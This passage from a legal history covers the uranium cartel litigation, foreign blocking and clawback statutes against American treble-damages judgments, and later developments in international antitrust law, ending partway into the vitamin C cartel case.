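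Gulf later sought documents held by two Canadian subsidiaries, Gulf Minerals Canada and Gulf Canada, to defend itself against antitrust claims in California and Illinois. Both subsidiaries were willing to hand them over but feared prosecution, and the energy minister refused consent. Gulf obtained letters rogatory from the American courts and asked the Supreme Court of Canada to enforce them. A Canadian court order would presumably have counted as a requirement under Canadian law, which would have made disclosure legal.

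The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the application on 18 March 1980 in *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gulf Canada Ltd*. Chief Justice Bora Laskin, writing for all five judges, held that enforcing the letters would be contrary to the government's stated public policy. He relied on the Ontario decision and the House of Lords ruling.

Westinghouse applied for documents from reluctant opponents, whereas Gulf's own subsidiaries were ready to cooperate. So the secrecy rules protected the government's policy as well as protecting Canadian companies from American plaintiffs, and they applied even when the companies would have preferred to disclose. Gulf applied partly because American courts were more lenient towards companies that had tried to get permission.

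### The Chicago order of November 1979

By 1979, Marshall had to decide whether the defendants in Westinghouse's Chicago suit could rely on the foreign secrecy laws. Ten of the 20 active defendants were withholding documents because of those laws. Two others, Phelps Dodge and Western Nuclear, had summarised three Australian documents so frankly that Westinghouse decided it did not need the originals.

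Marshall delayed his ruling, hoping the companies and governments would compromise. Gulf's lawyers wrote to Canada's prime minister in September 1979, without result. "Our hope has turned to despair," Marshall wrote in his decision of 7 November.

He first asked whether the court had power over each company and whether the company controlled the documents. Control was easier to establish for parent companies, because a parent that can elect most of a subsidiary's directors can normally obtain its papers. Engelhard, an American company that helped sell South African uranium, therefore controlled the files of its wholly owned subsidiaries in South Africa and Australia. The Canadian company Noranda did not control the papers of Kerr-Addison, in which it held only 43.8% of the shares.

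It is harder to show that a subsidiary controls its parent's files. Marshall looked at who ran the business. Albino had managed the daily uranium operations of both Rio Algom and its American subsidiary, and nine of the subsidiary's officers and directors had offices at the parent's Toronto headquarters. The subsidiary therefore had to produce documents held by the people who had managed its uranium business, even if the parent kept those documents in its own files. Westinghouse had too little evidence of a similar arrangement at Denison's American subsidiary, so Marshall turned down that request. He also excused Uranerz from producing papers held by the Canadian ministry.

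### Orders first, excuses later

Marshall took his rule for the next step from Société Internationale v. Rogers, a 1958 Supreme Court case. A Swiss company had sued to recover property that the United States seized during the Second World War, but Swiss law prevented it from producing its bank's records. The company produced more than 190,000 documents but still could not comply in full, so the trial court dismissed its case. The Supreme Court upheld the order to produce the records but reversed the dismissal, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and had reason to fear prosecution. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records.

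A judge can order a company to produce documents despite a foreign ban, and considers the company's excuses only when deciding how to punish it for not complying. When deciding whether to order production, Marshall weighed the importance of the American law behind the claim, the importance of the documents, and the chance that the foreign government would be flexible about its ban.

He thought the first two clearly favoured Westinghouse, because antitrust was central to American economic policy and Gulf had already admitted that an international cartel existed. Since three governments had passed laws to keep the documents secret, he inferred that the documents were probably "the heart and soul of plaintiffs' case". This inference goes a little too far. The Canadian regulations covered nearly all papers on uranium marketing over four years, which must also have included much routine material.

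The third factor gives little support for an order covering the Canadian documents. If a government might be flexible, a court has reason to issue an order, because the company may then persuade that government to relent. But Marshall himself described Canada as completely inflexible. He answered that an order could still lead to further disclosures, as Westinghouse's request for one already had, and would clarify what the two sides were arguing about.

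The companies had also asked Marshall to weigh American interests against those of Canada, Australia and South Africa. He called such a test "inherently unworkable" because the American and foreign policies directly contradicted each other, and he doubted that judges had the expertise to assess another country's economic policy. He added that if he had to choose, he would find it hard not to favour American antitrust law.

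There is a good argument for Marshall's approach. If judges gave a foreign interest more weight whenever a government passed a stronger secrecy law, any government could defeat an American lawsuit by making its law strict enough. But his reasoning also meant that Canada's interest in its own export policy counted for almost nothing at the first stage, however important that policy was to Canada.

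He ordered nine companies to produce everything they were withholding under foreign law by 2 January 1980, and Uranerz to produce what it still controlled. He said he did not want to force anyone to break foreign law, but did want each company to "feel the full measure of each sovereign's conflicting commands".

### The default in New Mexico

A court in Santa Fe had already imposed a much harsher penalty than the Utah fine. United Nuclear was suing General Atomic there, a partnership between Gulf and a Shell subsidiary, and demanded Gulf's cartel records after the Mary Kathleen papers became public.

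United had sent its first written questions on 31 December 1975, nearly nine months before Canada issued its regulations. General Atomic's answers the following April contained nothing about the cartel. For months General Atomic insisted that, as a partnership, it did not have to produce its partners' documents. Judge Edwin Felter rejected this argument repeatedly from November 1976. General Atomic first cited the Canadian regulations on 1 March 1977.

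In October 1977 Felter ordered General Atomic to produce the cartel documents as far as the law allowed, and to ask Canada for a waiver covering the rest. Canada refused. Just after the trial began, Felter accused General Atomic of "stonewalling". He later found that it had deliberately kept cartel documents in Canada "to court legal impediments" to their release. On 2 March 1978 he stopped the trial and entered a default judgment against General Atomic.

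The default judgment freed United from both of its supply contracts. Felter also awarded United about $8.3 million, before an adjustment for advance payments. He awarded about $16 million to Indiana & Michigan Electric, a utility that was buying uranium from General Atomic, and ordered General Atomic to deliver the 5 million pounds it had promised. The New Mexico Supreme Court valued the whole judgment at nearly $1 billion, an amount the fine in Utah would have taken more than 270 years to reach.

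### Did Gulf hide the documents in Canada?

Felter's finding mattered a great deal because the Société decision protects companies that cannot comply despite acting in good faith. A company that moves its papers to a country to benefit from a secrecy law has caused its own inability to comply.

The location of the papers is weak evidence against Gulf. Gulf Minerals Canada had represented it in the Club, so many of the records would probably have been in Canada anyway. United also did not mention the cartel, which was not yet widely known, in its first questions. But Gulf's American executives had taken part too. At least two senior officials from the division that became General Atomic attended the Club's meetings, and others received reports. Some of the papers should therefore have been in Gulf's American offices, and United eventually obtained revealing memos from those offices.

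General Atomic's conduct is stronger evidence of bad faith. It said nothing about the cartel even when no Canadian regulation stopped it from speaking, and its reasons for withholding documents changed over time. In August 1977 it objected to United's questions about the cartel without mentioning the Canadian law, then relied on that law in its answers. This pattern suggests that Gulf wanted to withhold the documents and found the regulations useful, but does not prove that it stored them in Canada for that purpose.

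Payne also thought that Gulf had tried to arrange its own legal protection. In September 1972, one of Gulf's lawyers advised that the more deeply the Canadian government became involved in the cartel, "the better the degree of protection for Gulf". The advice was about the defence that Canada had compelled Gulf to join, not about storing documents, but it made the New Mexico court less inclined to see Gulf as an innocent victim of Canadian policy.

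Gulf's main defence was that Canada had ordered its cartel activities, and General Atomic argued that American courts therefore could not examine them. Payne replied that without the missing records he could not tell what Canada had ordered, or whether Gulf had gone further and acted against competitors inside the United States. The documents Canada was withholding might have helped Gulf. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had also publicly contradicted the defence in October 1977, when he told Parliament that the claim that the government had forced companies into the cartel was "obviously a spurious argument".

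### Caught between two countries

By 1980, a company in Gulf's position risked prosecution in Canada if it released the documents and losing its case in the United States if it did not. It could ask Ottawa for consent, but Ottawa always refused. It could apply to the Canadian courts, but the Supreme Court of Canada had ruled out that option. These efforts might still persuade an American judge to impose a lighter penalty, but the company would find out only at the sanctions stage.

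Payne emphasised that Felter had never ordered anyone to break Canadian law, which is true of the wording of his orders. But a company that obeyed Canadian law could still lose its case because the documents were missing. For a business facing a billion-dollar judgment, that penalty differs little from an order to produce the documents.

Gulf was partly responsible for its problem, because it could have searched its files and answered fully before September 1976. A company that received its first request after that date would not have had that chance, and a default judgment would have punished it for a conflict between two governments.

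### The diplomatic protests

The British government protested to the State Department about the grant of immunity to the RTZ witnesses. It expressed a "strong hope" that the Justice Department would "desist from its attempts to undermine these procedures", meaning the rules that protect witnesses in civil cases. In the early 1950s, Britain had already ordered the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company not to comply with an American subpoena in an investigation of an alleged oil cartel.

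Canada argued in numerous diplomatic notes that releasing any of the documents would harm its national interests. Marshall treated these protests mainly as evidence of how flexible the foreign governments might be, and put off any other use of them until he considered penalties.

The protests had even less effect in New Mexico. The State Department forwarded Canada's letters to the court but said it took no position on them and that forwarding them implied nothing about American foreign relations. Payne took this neutrality, the congressional hearings, and the criminal case against Gulf as signs that the American government did not mind if courts examined the cartel.

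Canada challenged this reading in its brief to the U.S. Supreme Court in the General Atomic case. The Canadian Competition Policy Record reported that Canada complained that judges seemed to take the State Department's silence as a lack of interest, and suggested that the department resume presenting foreign governments' views to the courts. Canada also objected to orders that made companies choose between breaking Canadian criminal law and facing "massive default judgments". The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 20 April 1981, which left the New Mexico judgment in force.

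## Laws against enforcing American antitrust judgments

Judge Marshall entered a default judgment against nine foreign companies in January 1979, even though documents had been kept out of his Chicago court. The companies then needed protection from the judgment itself. Between 1978 and 1985, South Africa, Australia, Britain and Canada passed laws that offered some, while France tightened its controls on evidence.

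The new laws combined four powers. A government could forbid companies to comply with a foreign order. Its courts could refuse to enforce a foreign judgment, or a minister could reduce the amount the courts would enforce. A defendant that had already paid could sue at home to recover some of the money, a remedy known as clawback.

| Law | Forbids compliance | Refuses enforcement | Reduces the sum | Clawback | Main cause |
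|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1978 | Yes, for business information | Yes, unless a minister consents | No | No | Uranium |
| Australia, 1979 | No | Yes, by order | Yes, by order | No | Uranium |
| Britain, 1980 | Yes, by direction | Yes, automatically for multiple damages | No | Yes, automatically | Shipping and uranium |
| France, 1980 | Yes, for evidence | No | No | No | Mainly shipping |
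| Australia, 1984 | Yes, by order | Yes, by order | Yes, by order | Yes, after an order | Uranium |
| Canada, 1985 | Yes, by order | Yes, by order | Yes, by order | Yes, after an order | Uranium and other trade disputes |

### Uranium and shipping

Australia's first law on judgments was a direct response to Westinghouse. It took effect on 15 March 1979, ten weeks after the default judgment. The Government of Australia's memorandum to other Commonwealth countries, *Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments and Orders and the Service of Process* (1980), said that the Australian defendants faced a possible judgment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Sornarajah warned in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction of U.S. Antitrust Laws* that awards on this scale could cripple the uranium industries of many countries.

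John Nott, the trade secretary, described two British grievances to the House of Commons when he introduced his bill in November 1979, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament. The first was Westinghouse's claim against RTZ. The second was the indictment that June of shipping companies that had fixed rates across the North Atlantic, including two consortia with large British interests. The companies did not contest the charges and paid fines of more than $6 million. They then faced private suits for damages that Nott thought might exceed $1.5 billion after trebling.

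The French law also originated in shipping, as it extended a 1968 statute on shipping documents to commercial information in general. France had less need for a law on judgments because Westinghouse had not sued Uranex. Canada acted last, four years after its uranium producers had settled. Its Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act replaced improvised rules for one industry with powers the government could use in any trade dispute.

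### Forbidding compliance

The UK's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* let the trade secretary act against foreign measures that regulated international trade, applied to what British businesses did outside the foreign country, and threatened British trading interests. The trade secretary first named the measures in an order, which either House of Parliament could annul. He could then require businesses to report any demands they received and direct them not to comply.

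A separate power let the minister block demands for documents and commercial information. He could block a demand that infringed British sovereignty or harmed national security or foreign relations. He could also block one made before any court case had begun, or one that asked a company to disclose what relevant documents it held instead of naming particular documents. The last two grounds put into statute the main objections in the RTZ case, which were to the grand jury's inquiry and to broad American discovery.

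The Act also let a minister certify that a foreign court's request infringed British sovereignty, and British courts had to accept the certificate as conclusive. Lord Mackay, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, said that the Law Lords had already accepted in the RTZ case that judges should follow the government on such matters (Hansard, 1980). The certificate would save argument in future cases, but it left judges unable to check whether the government was right.

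A business that knowingly disobeyed a direction committed a crime and risked a fine. Lord Renton found it odd to prosecute companies for breaking rules meant to protect them, and suggested that the government seek court injunctions instead. Australia adopted that remedy in its *Foreign Proceedings (Excess of Jurisdiction) Act 1984*. If the Attorney-General had prohibited the release of a document and had reason to think its holder might release it anyway, a court could order the holder not to. The Attorney-General could also forbid Australian citizens and residents to testify abroad about documents held in Australia.

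South Africa required a minister's permission before anyone could supply business information in response to certain foreign orders. France made it a crime to seek or disclose commercial information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through channels that treaties and French law allowed.

These prohibitions could leave a company, like Gulf, facing conflicting commands from two countries. In 1987, in a case involving the French law, the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed that an American judge could order a party to produce evidence despite such a ban. *Obtaining Discovery Abroad* (2000) reproduces the Court's observation that the law, taken literally, would forbid an American judge to order even simple discovery from a French party. Under the Court's approach, judges should consider blocking statutes as evidence of a foreign government's interest in secrecy but need not obey them.

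### Refusing or reducing a judgment

A government has more control over a foreign judgment when its own courts are asked to enforce it. Australia's *Foreign Antitrust Judgments (Restriction of Enforcement) Act 1979* let the Attorney-General declare a foreign antitrust judgment unenforceable if the foreign court had acted inconsistently with international law or comity and enforcement might harm Australian trade. He could also do so simply to protect the national interest in trade. If the judgment awarded money, he could instead reduce the amount that Australian courts would enforce.

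The 1984 Act kept both options and added a rule that money the plaintiff had already collected counted toward the reduced judgment. If the Attorney-General reduced a $300 million judgment to $100 million and the plaintiff had already collected $60 million in the United States, an Australian court could enforce only the remaining $40 million. Without that rule, the plaintiff might have collected the full $100 million in Australia on top of the $60 million.

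South Africa's law required a minister's consent before a plaintiff could enforce a judgment that the law covered. Canada followed the Australian pattern and let its Attorney General block or reduce an antitrust judgment that harmed significant Canadian trading interests or infringed Canadian sovereignty.

Britain automatically barred its courts from enforcing any judgment in which a foreign court had set damages by doubling, trebling or otherwise multiplying the plaintiff's loss, including judgments from before the Act. The minister could extend the ban to judgments under particular foreign competition laws, so another country could not avoid it simply by replacing treble damages with something similar.

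Lord Mackay also expected that a company could argue its case in Chicago with less risk to its property at home, because British courts would not enforce a treble-damages award in any case.

The automatic rule could also deprive a plaintiff of compensation. If an American court trebled a loss of $100 million and the defendant had property only in Britain, the plaintiff could not recover even the original $100 million there. British courts later limited the rule's effect on judgments that combined several sums. The boxer Lennox Lewis won a New York judgment against his managers and promoters that included multiple damages. According to the LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2003), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, the English court held that it could remove the sum for multiple damages and enforce the rest.

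### The British clawback

Clawback was the most novel part of the British Act. Its purpose, according to the Department of Trade's *Protection of Trading Interests Bill Notes on Clauses*, was to stop foreign plaintiffs from enriching themselves unjustly at the expense of British citizens and businesses. The defendant could sue the plaintiff in a British court for

amount recoverable = amount paid × (total award − compensation) / total award

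Suppose an American court finds a loss of $100 million and trebles it to $300 million. A British company that pays the whole award can claim back the $200 million that exceeds the loss, leaving the plaintiff with $100 million.

If the company has paid only $150 million, the Act treats a third of that payment as compensation and lets the company reclaim the other $100 million. The plaintiff keeps $50 million, half of what it lost. The formula works as Parliament intended when the defendant pays in full, but it can undercompensate a plaintiff who collects only part of the award.

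The Act allowed clawback only for defendants who were British citizens, companies incorporated in Britain or one of its dependent territories, or persons carrying on business in Britain. It excluded individuals living in the United States when the case began and companies with their principal place of business there. A company that did business in the United States also had no claim if the case concerned activities carried on exclusively there. RTZ could probably have met these conditions, since the Club's members had reached most of their known agreements outside the United States.

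Nott confirmed that even a Frenchman could use the law if he did business in Britain. John Prescott, an opposition member of Parliament, objected that it would also help shipping companies that avoided tax by registering in places such as Bermuda.

The American government sent a diplomatic note about the bill on 9 November 1979, and Britain replied on 27 November, according to Hansard (1979). The draft had denied clawback to a company only if it had carried on the relevant activities exclusively in the foreign country and through a branch or establishment there. In response to the note, Nott removed the branch requirement, which widened the exclusion slightly.

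### Australia's version

Australia added clawback in 1984, but a company could use it only after the Attorney-General had blocked or reduced the foreign judgment. In the British debate, John Smith, speaking for the opposition, had worried that the minister could not stop a company from bringing a clawback suit that harmed the national interest. Australia's rule avoided much of that risk, but it also meant that companies could not count on clawback.

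The Australian remedy could also be far more generous. If the Attorney-General declared a judgment wholly unenforceable, the defendant could recover everything it had paid, including the compensatory part of the damages. If he reduced the amount payable, the defendant could recover whatever it had paid above the reduced amount. If the judgment was against several defendants, the Act divided the reduced amount equally among them.

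The table applies these rules to a loss of $100 million and a judgment of $300 million.

| Payment | Recoverable in Britain | Recoverable in Australia if the minister sets $100 million | Recoverable in Australia if the minister blocks the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole defendant pays $300 million | $200 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| A sole defendant pays $150 million | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |
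| One of ten defendants pays all $300 million | $200 million | $290 million | $300 million |

In the last row, British law leaves the company bearing the full loss that ten conspirators caused, while Australian law with the reduced sum leaves it bearing only $10 million. Australia thus gave defendants a remedy for joint and several liability as well as for trebling. But if the plaintiff had collected nothing from the other nine, it would be left with compensation for only a tenth of its loss.

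Australian clawback was available to fewer parties than British clawback, because a foreign company did not qualify merely by doing business in Australia. The other important difference was that a plaintiff's related companies also had to pay. If Westinghouse owed an Australian company money under the Act, that company could claim it from a Westinghouse subsidiary.

### Property in the United States

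A British or Australian statute could not stop an American court from seizing a mine in Utah. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that some British companies, such as RTZ, owned so much in the United States that refusing to enforce American judgments in Britain might be "largely academic".

Clawback could make it more expensive for a plaintiff to seize such property, but only if the plaintiff had assets in Britain. Parliament let British courts hear clawback claims against people outside their jurisdiction, but American courts were very unlikely to enforce the resulting judgments, which contradicted American antitrust policy. If RTZ had won a $200 million clawback judgment against Westinghouse and Westinghouse had owned $30 million of property in Britain, RTZ could have expected to collect about $30 million.

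Even that might have been optimistic, because multinationals often hold foreign property through subsidiaries. Jeffrey Thomas, an opposition member, proposed letting British companies recover from an American plaintiff's subsidiaries, but the government refused. Nott said that English law treated a subsidiary as separate from its parent, and that he did not want Britain to claim the kind of jurisdiction it condemned in the United States (Hansard, 1979). Australia's lawmakers evidently did not share Nott's objections in 1984.

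The British Act counted money seized from a defendant's subsidiary as paid by the defendant only if the defendant wholly owned the subsidiary. RTZ shared ownership of Rio Algom with other investors, so if Westinghouse had seized the American assets that Rio Algom controlled, RTZ could not have claimed the money back on its own behalf.

Governments could partly solve the problem by enforcing one another's clawback judgments. The British Act provided for such arrangements, and Parliament broadened the provision in 1982. A 1994 UK order covered Australian judgments for the recovery of multiple damages, but only if Australia's Attorney-General had found the foreign court's conduct contrary to international law, comity or international practice. A finding based solely on Australia's national interest was not enough.

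Australia had noticed the risk to property in third countries much earlier. In its 1980 memorandum, it warned that the uranium companies owned assets elsewhere in the Commonwealth, where courts might still enforce an American judgment. It asked that a draft law on enforcing foreign judgments, which other Commonwealth countries might adopt, clearly exclude multiple damages.

### How often governments used the powers

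Only one of these powers is known to have been used directly against Westinghouse's judgment. On 6 June 1979, Australia's Attorney-General declared the default judgment unenforceable in Australia. The order had no immediate financial effect because Marshall had not yet set any damages, but it meant that Westinghouse could not enforce the judgment against the Australian defendants' property in Australia.

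Nott hoped to have "little cause" to use his discretionary powers. But *United Kingdom* (1982), a collection of official documents, records that on 30 June 1982 the British government made an order against American rules that prohibited exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. That dispute concerned foreign policy, not antitrust.

The British government used the Act in 1983, after Laker Airways, a bankrupt British airline, filed an antitrust suit in Washington accusing British Airways, British Caledonian and other companies of conspiring to drive it out of business. The government restricted British Airways' and British Caledonian's compliance with American antitrust measures, and the British embassy in Washington recorded an American protest in a telegram.

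The American and English courts issued conflicting rulings in the case. *United States* (1984), a published set of the American rulings, shows that the Washington court barred several other airlines from seeking protection in England, while the English Court of Appeal ruled against Laker. The House of Lords then allowed Laker to continue its American suit in July 1984. A ministerial order under the Act therefore did not guarantee that British courts would stop an American suit, in this case one brought by a British company.

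Canada later used its law mainly outside antitrust. From 1990 it issued orders forbidding Canadian companies to comply with American restrictions on trade with Cuba.

None of the uranium producers could use clawback, which required a judgment for damages and a payment under it, because Westinghouse settled before any court set damages. Clawback did not cover settlements, the most common outcome of an antitrust suit, so a company that settled because it feared a treble award could not recover any of what it paid.

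These laws may still have influenced the settlements by reducing what Westinghouse could hope to collect abroad. But Gulf Oil, an American company that the laws hardly protected, also got favourable terms, which suggests that doubts about Westinghouse's case mattered more. There is no public evidence that any producer paid less because of the laws.

British ministers were fairly open about clawback's political purpose. Nott acknowledged that it would have limited application, and said the government wanted to demonstrate "our strong disapproval of the principle of punitive damages". Elwyn-Jones suggested that Parliament might do better to drop the clause if it would anger the Americans without achieving much. Renton thought clawback would work in some cases, and Parliament kept the clause.

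### Were treble damages a punishment?

Countries had long refused to enforce one another's criminal fines. Britain and Australia argued that treble damages should be treated the same way because only a third of the money compensated the plaintiff's loss. Lord Mackay complained that a company could pay a criminal fine and then face a punitive private suit over the same conduct, without the protections of a criminal trial.

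Existing law only partly supported this argument. An English court had called treble damages a penalty in 1889, but the Department of Trade acknowledged that later decisions had interpreted the word more narrowly. In 1893 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, adopted a definition that focused on penalties payable to the state, whereas treble damages went to a private plaintiff. Australia admitted in its memorandum that they might not qualify as a penalty, though it cited some American decisions that supported treating two-thirds of an award as one. Britain therefore had good reason to settle the question by statute.

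In a diplomatic note, the American government defended treble damages as a deterrent that encouraged victims to act as "private Attornies General". This argument explained why the awards exceeded the victims' losses, but it also supported the British view that private plaintiffs performed a public function. Mackay replied that a plaintiff acted in its own financial interest, without a prosecutor's impartial discretion. Nott suspected that Westinghouse had left the French producers out of its suit because of its business interests in France.

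The case for treble damages as a deterrent is stronger than the British ministers acknowledged. Suppose a cartel takes $100 million from its customers and has a one-in-three chance of having to pay damages. Treble damages would make its expected bill $100 million, which cancels the gain, while ordinary damages would make it about $33 million and leave the cartel profitable. A fully effective clawback would restore that profit. On this view, Britain was protecting price-fixers even though it let their victims keep compensation.

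This argument holds only if the United States was entitled to deter the conduct. The foreign governments denied that, and blamed the American embargo for the cartel. John Shenefield, a senior Justice Department official, partly agreed in January 1980, tracing the cartel's origin to "a major anti-competitive action by our own Government". But the embargo does not justify making American middlemen pay the Club's higher prices.

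Britain would have opposed the effects test even if American courts had awarded only single damages. Renton pointed out that Britain's own customs and tax authorities could impose triple penalties but did not try to enforce them abroad. Britain's clawback law nevertheless left the compensatory part of an award untouched, which Mackay defended as a way to minimise direct confrontation between the two countries' courts.

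## How antitrust law changed after the uranium cases

While Britain, Australia and Canada were protecting themselves against American judgments, Australia and Canada were also negotiating with the United States. The United States signed an antitrust agreement with Australia in June 1982 and an understanding with Canada in March 1984. Both provided for early warning and consultation, and both came about largely because of the uranium dispute. American law on foreign cartels also changed over the next four decades, but mostly because of disputes about exports, insurance, an aircraft crash and vitamins.

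### The agreements with Australia and Canada

Governments had agreed to consult each other about antitrust before the uranium cases. The Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Canada and United States Reach New Antitrust Understanding* traces the first Canadian arrangement to 1959, after an American case against Canadian patent holders restricting imports of American radios and televisions. A note in *Australia-United States* (1982) records that the United States signed an agreement with West Germany in June 1976, four months before Westinghouse filed its antitrust suit. Similar disputes over uranium and Saskatchewan potash then put new strain on US relations with Canada. In June 1977 the US Attorney General, Griffin Bell, met ministers in Ottawa, and officials began to negotiate a stronger arrangement.

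Australia got its agreement first. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreement Relating to Cooperation on Antitrust Matters*, the American agencies had to notify Australia of any investigation that might affect its policies or interests, if possible before a grand jury met or anyone received a subpoena. Australia could then request consultations, which the United States could not refuse. The agencies had to give "the fullest consideration" to changing or dropping the case, and Australia had to give the same consideration to changing its own policy.

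The agreement lists four kinds of conduct that deserve particular attention, and the uranium companies had engaged in at least two. One is discussing export policy with the Australian government, as the producers did with Sir Reginald Swartz in 1972. Another is exporting natural resources only to countries other than the United States, which covers most of what the Club divided up. Sales to Westinghouse would have been harder to fit into this category, because the agreement excludes goods meant for re-export to the United States, where middlemen's uranium generally went for processing.

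Australia could also disclose a policy in advance. If the American agencies concluded that the policy gave no reason for antitrust action, Australia could ask for that conclusion in writing, and companies could then ask whether the agencies would challenge the companies' own plans. This procedure would have given the producers a much safer basis for cooperation than an official's assurance, but using it in 1972 would have meant telling the American government about the Club.

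The most novel term covered private suits. If the two governments had already consulted about the conduct, Australia could ask the American government to take part in the case, and the American government had to report the outcome of the consultations to the court. Such a report would have made it harder for Justice Payne to read the State Department's neutrality as consent in the New Mexico case, but a judge could still have ignored it.

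Australia's Attorney-General, Peter Durack, reportedly said that the agreement went "as far as you possibly can without changing American law", but the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *United States and Australia Reach Antitrust Agreement* called the American concessions modest. It also cited press reports that Australia would probably drop its planned clawback law, but Australia passed the law two years later.

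The Canadian text, printed in the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Memorandum of Understanding*, requires at least ten business days' notice, where possible, of any investigation likely to look into foreign activity that the other government "required, encouraged or approved". American courts excused only conduct that a government had required, so the text let Canada make its case for policies that would not have given its companies a defence in court.

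In return, Canada agreed that it would not normally discourage companies from answering American requests for information. If disclosure would harm a significant national interest, Canada would normally consult the United States before blocking it. The United States agreed to look for evidence at home first and to keep its requests narrow. If Canada asked, the American government also had to report any consultations to a court hearing a private suit. It could offer the court its views even if the two governments had not consulted.

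The understanding states that it is not an international agreement, so neither government could enforce it. Canada passed its own blocking law the following year. Consultation therefore made conflict less likely, but each government could still use its own laws to oppose the other.

### Asking the other country to investigate

In the 1990s, governments went further by adopting positive comity. Under this practice, a country harmed by a cartel in another country can ask that country to investigate under its own law before starting a case itself. The country asked can refuse. The United States agreed to this practice with the European Commission in 1991 and with Canada in 1995. In 1997 the Justice Department used the procedure to ask the Commission to investigate whether European airlines were favouring their own reservation system over an American rival.

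Officials also became more willing to collect evidence for each other. In 1994, at the U.S. Department of Justice's request, Congress passed a law to help the department obtain evidence abroad. Under a 1999 agreement, the United States and Australia may help each other whether or not the conduct at issue would break the helping country's own antitrust law. Under the 1995 agreement with Canada, as published by Canada's Competition Bureau, officials are to notify the other country as soon as they know that a case calls for it.

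These arrangements work best against private cartels that both governments want to stop. In the uranium case, the United States would have been asking Canada to investigate a scheme that the Canadian cabinet had approved. Canada did not prosecute until years later, and the case never reached trial.

### The 1982 Act on foreign trade

Congress passed the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act in October 1982, mainly to reassure American exporters who feared that selling jointly abroad would break antitrust law at home. The Act had a different origin from the agreements, but it also limited foreign cartels' exposure to American antitrust law.

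The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 leaves the Sherman Act in force for import trade. For other foreign trade, a plaintiff must show that the conduct had a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic or import trade, or on an American exporter's business. That effect must also give rise to the plaintiff's claim. The foreseeability requirement differs from the older effects test, which required that the parties intended to affect American trade.

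In Minn-Chem v. Agrium, a 2012 case about an alleged potash cartel, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an effect need only be "reasonably proximate" to count as "direct". The court rejected a stricter reading that required the effect to be immediate (Briggs and Bitton, 2015, *Heisenberg's Uncertainty Principle, Extraterritoriality and Comity*).

The choice between the two readings could have decided part of the uranium litigation. Suppose the Club raised its price to a Japanese utility, which then bought from an American mine and pushed up the price there. On the stricter reading, the American increase might be too remote because it depended on the utility's decision. On the Chicago court's reading, the increase could be enough if buyers predictably responded that way, and Nuexco's reports from 1974 would have been useful evidence that they did. Westinghouse would not have needed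 this argument for its claim that foreign and American producers had made a deal about uranium imports, because the Act does not restrict claims about import trade.

In 2004 the Supreme Court further limited who could sue. In Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran, foreign companies that had bought vitamins outside the United States sought damages under American antitrust law from an international cartel. The Court held that they could not sue over a foreign loss that was independent of the cartel's effect in the United States. A Spanish utility overcharged by the Club would probably face the same obstacle today.

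The uranium dispute did have an effect here. Britain and the Netherlands told the Court in a brief that private American suits had led several countries to pass blocking and clawback laws. The Court noted that treble damages for conduct abroad had caused considerable controversy. Briggs and Bitton trace that resentment essentially to the uranium cases.

### Blocking statutes in American discovery

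The Supreme Court's main decision on blocking statutes is Aérospatiale (1987), which arose from an aircraft crash in Iowa. Two French state-owned manufacturers argued that French law forbade them to hand over documents except through the Hague Evidence Convention, the treaty at issue in the RTZ case. All nine justices agreed that the Convention was not the only permissible route, and five refused to require litigants to try it first.

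The Court told trial judges to weigh five things before ordering production:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the plaintiff can get it another way
- how far each country's interests would suffer if the company did or did not comply

Under Aérospatiale, Judge Marshall would have had to weigh the two countries' interests, including Canada's export policy, before issuing his 1979 order. He had refused to weigh them, but he might well have reached the same result if he had, since the documents were central to the case and Westinghouse had few other ways to get them.

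American judges have continued to penalise companies that rely on foreign secrecy laws. *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, cites a 2019 decision that upheld contempt penalties against Chinese banks for withholding information that Chinese law forbade them to disclose. The banks had not shown good faith, and the investigation concerned national security. In a 2001 case about American sanctions on Cuba, a court gave little weight to Canadian and British blocking laws because it saw no evidence that either government had enforced them. A blocking law therefore protects a company better in American courts if its government prosecutes people who disobey it.

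### A true conflict of laws

In Hartford Fire (1993), plaintiffs accused American insurers and London reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) of conspiring to withhold cover from the American market unless insurers changed their standard terms. The British government told the Supreme Court that Parliament had its own regulatory system for the London market and that the reinsurers' conduct was consistent with British law and policy.

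The Court let the case proceed by five votes to four. It found no conflict between American and British law because British law allowed the alleged conduct but did not require it, so the reinsurers could obey both. The Court added that conduct abroad can violate American antitrust law even if the foreign government strongly encourages it.

Under Hartford Fire, most comity arguments in the uranium case would have failed, because only Canada is known to have ordered companies to follow the Club's rules. The Court's approach was also narrower than the 1984 Canadian understanding, under which a country could have a significant national interest in an activity with which its government had no connection.

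Lower courts still disagree about what remains of the older balancing approach. Some consider only whether there is a true conflict. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, gives that question the most weight but also considers the other Mannington factors, as it did in the case that most closely resembles the uranium litigation.

### The vitamin C cartel

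In 2005, American buyers of vitamin C sued four Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices and limiting supply. Chinese companies had captured about 60% of the world market by 2001 after a price war. The defendants largely accepted that they had coordinated prices but argued that Chinese law required it.

The Chinese system somewhat resembled Canada's export permits. Under a notice issued in 2002, an exporter had to submit each contract to an official chamber of commerce. The chamber checked the contract against a price the industry had negotiated and stamped it with a seal, called a chop, which the exporter showed to customs. The minimum price was $3.35 per kilogram, but the manufacturers often tried to charge much more. In June 2003 six of them agreed on a floor of $9.20, and within weeks all six were quoting less.

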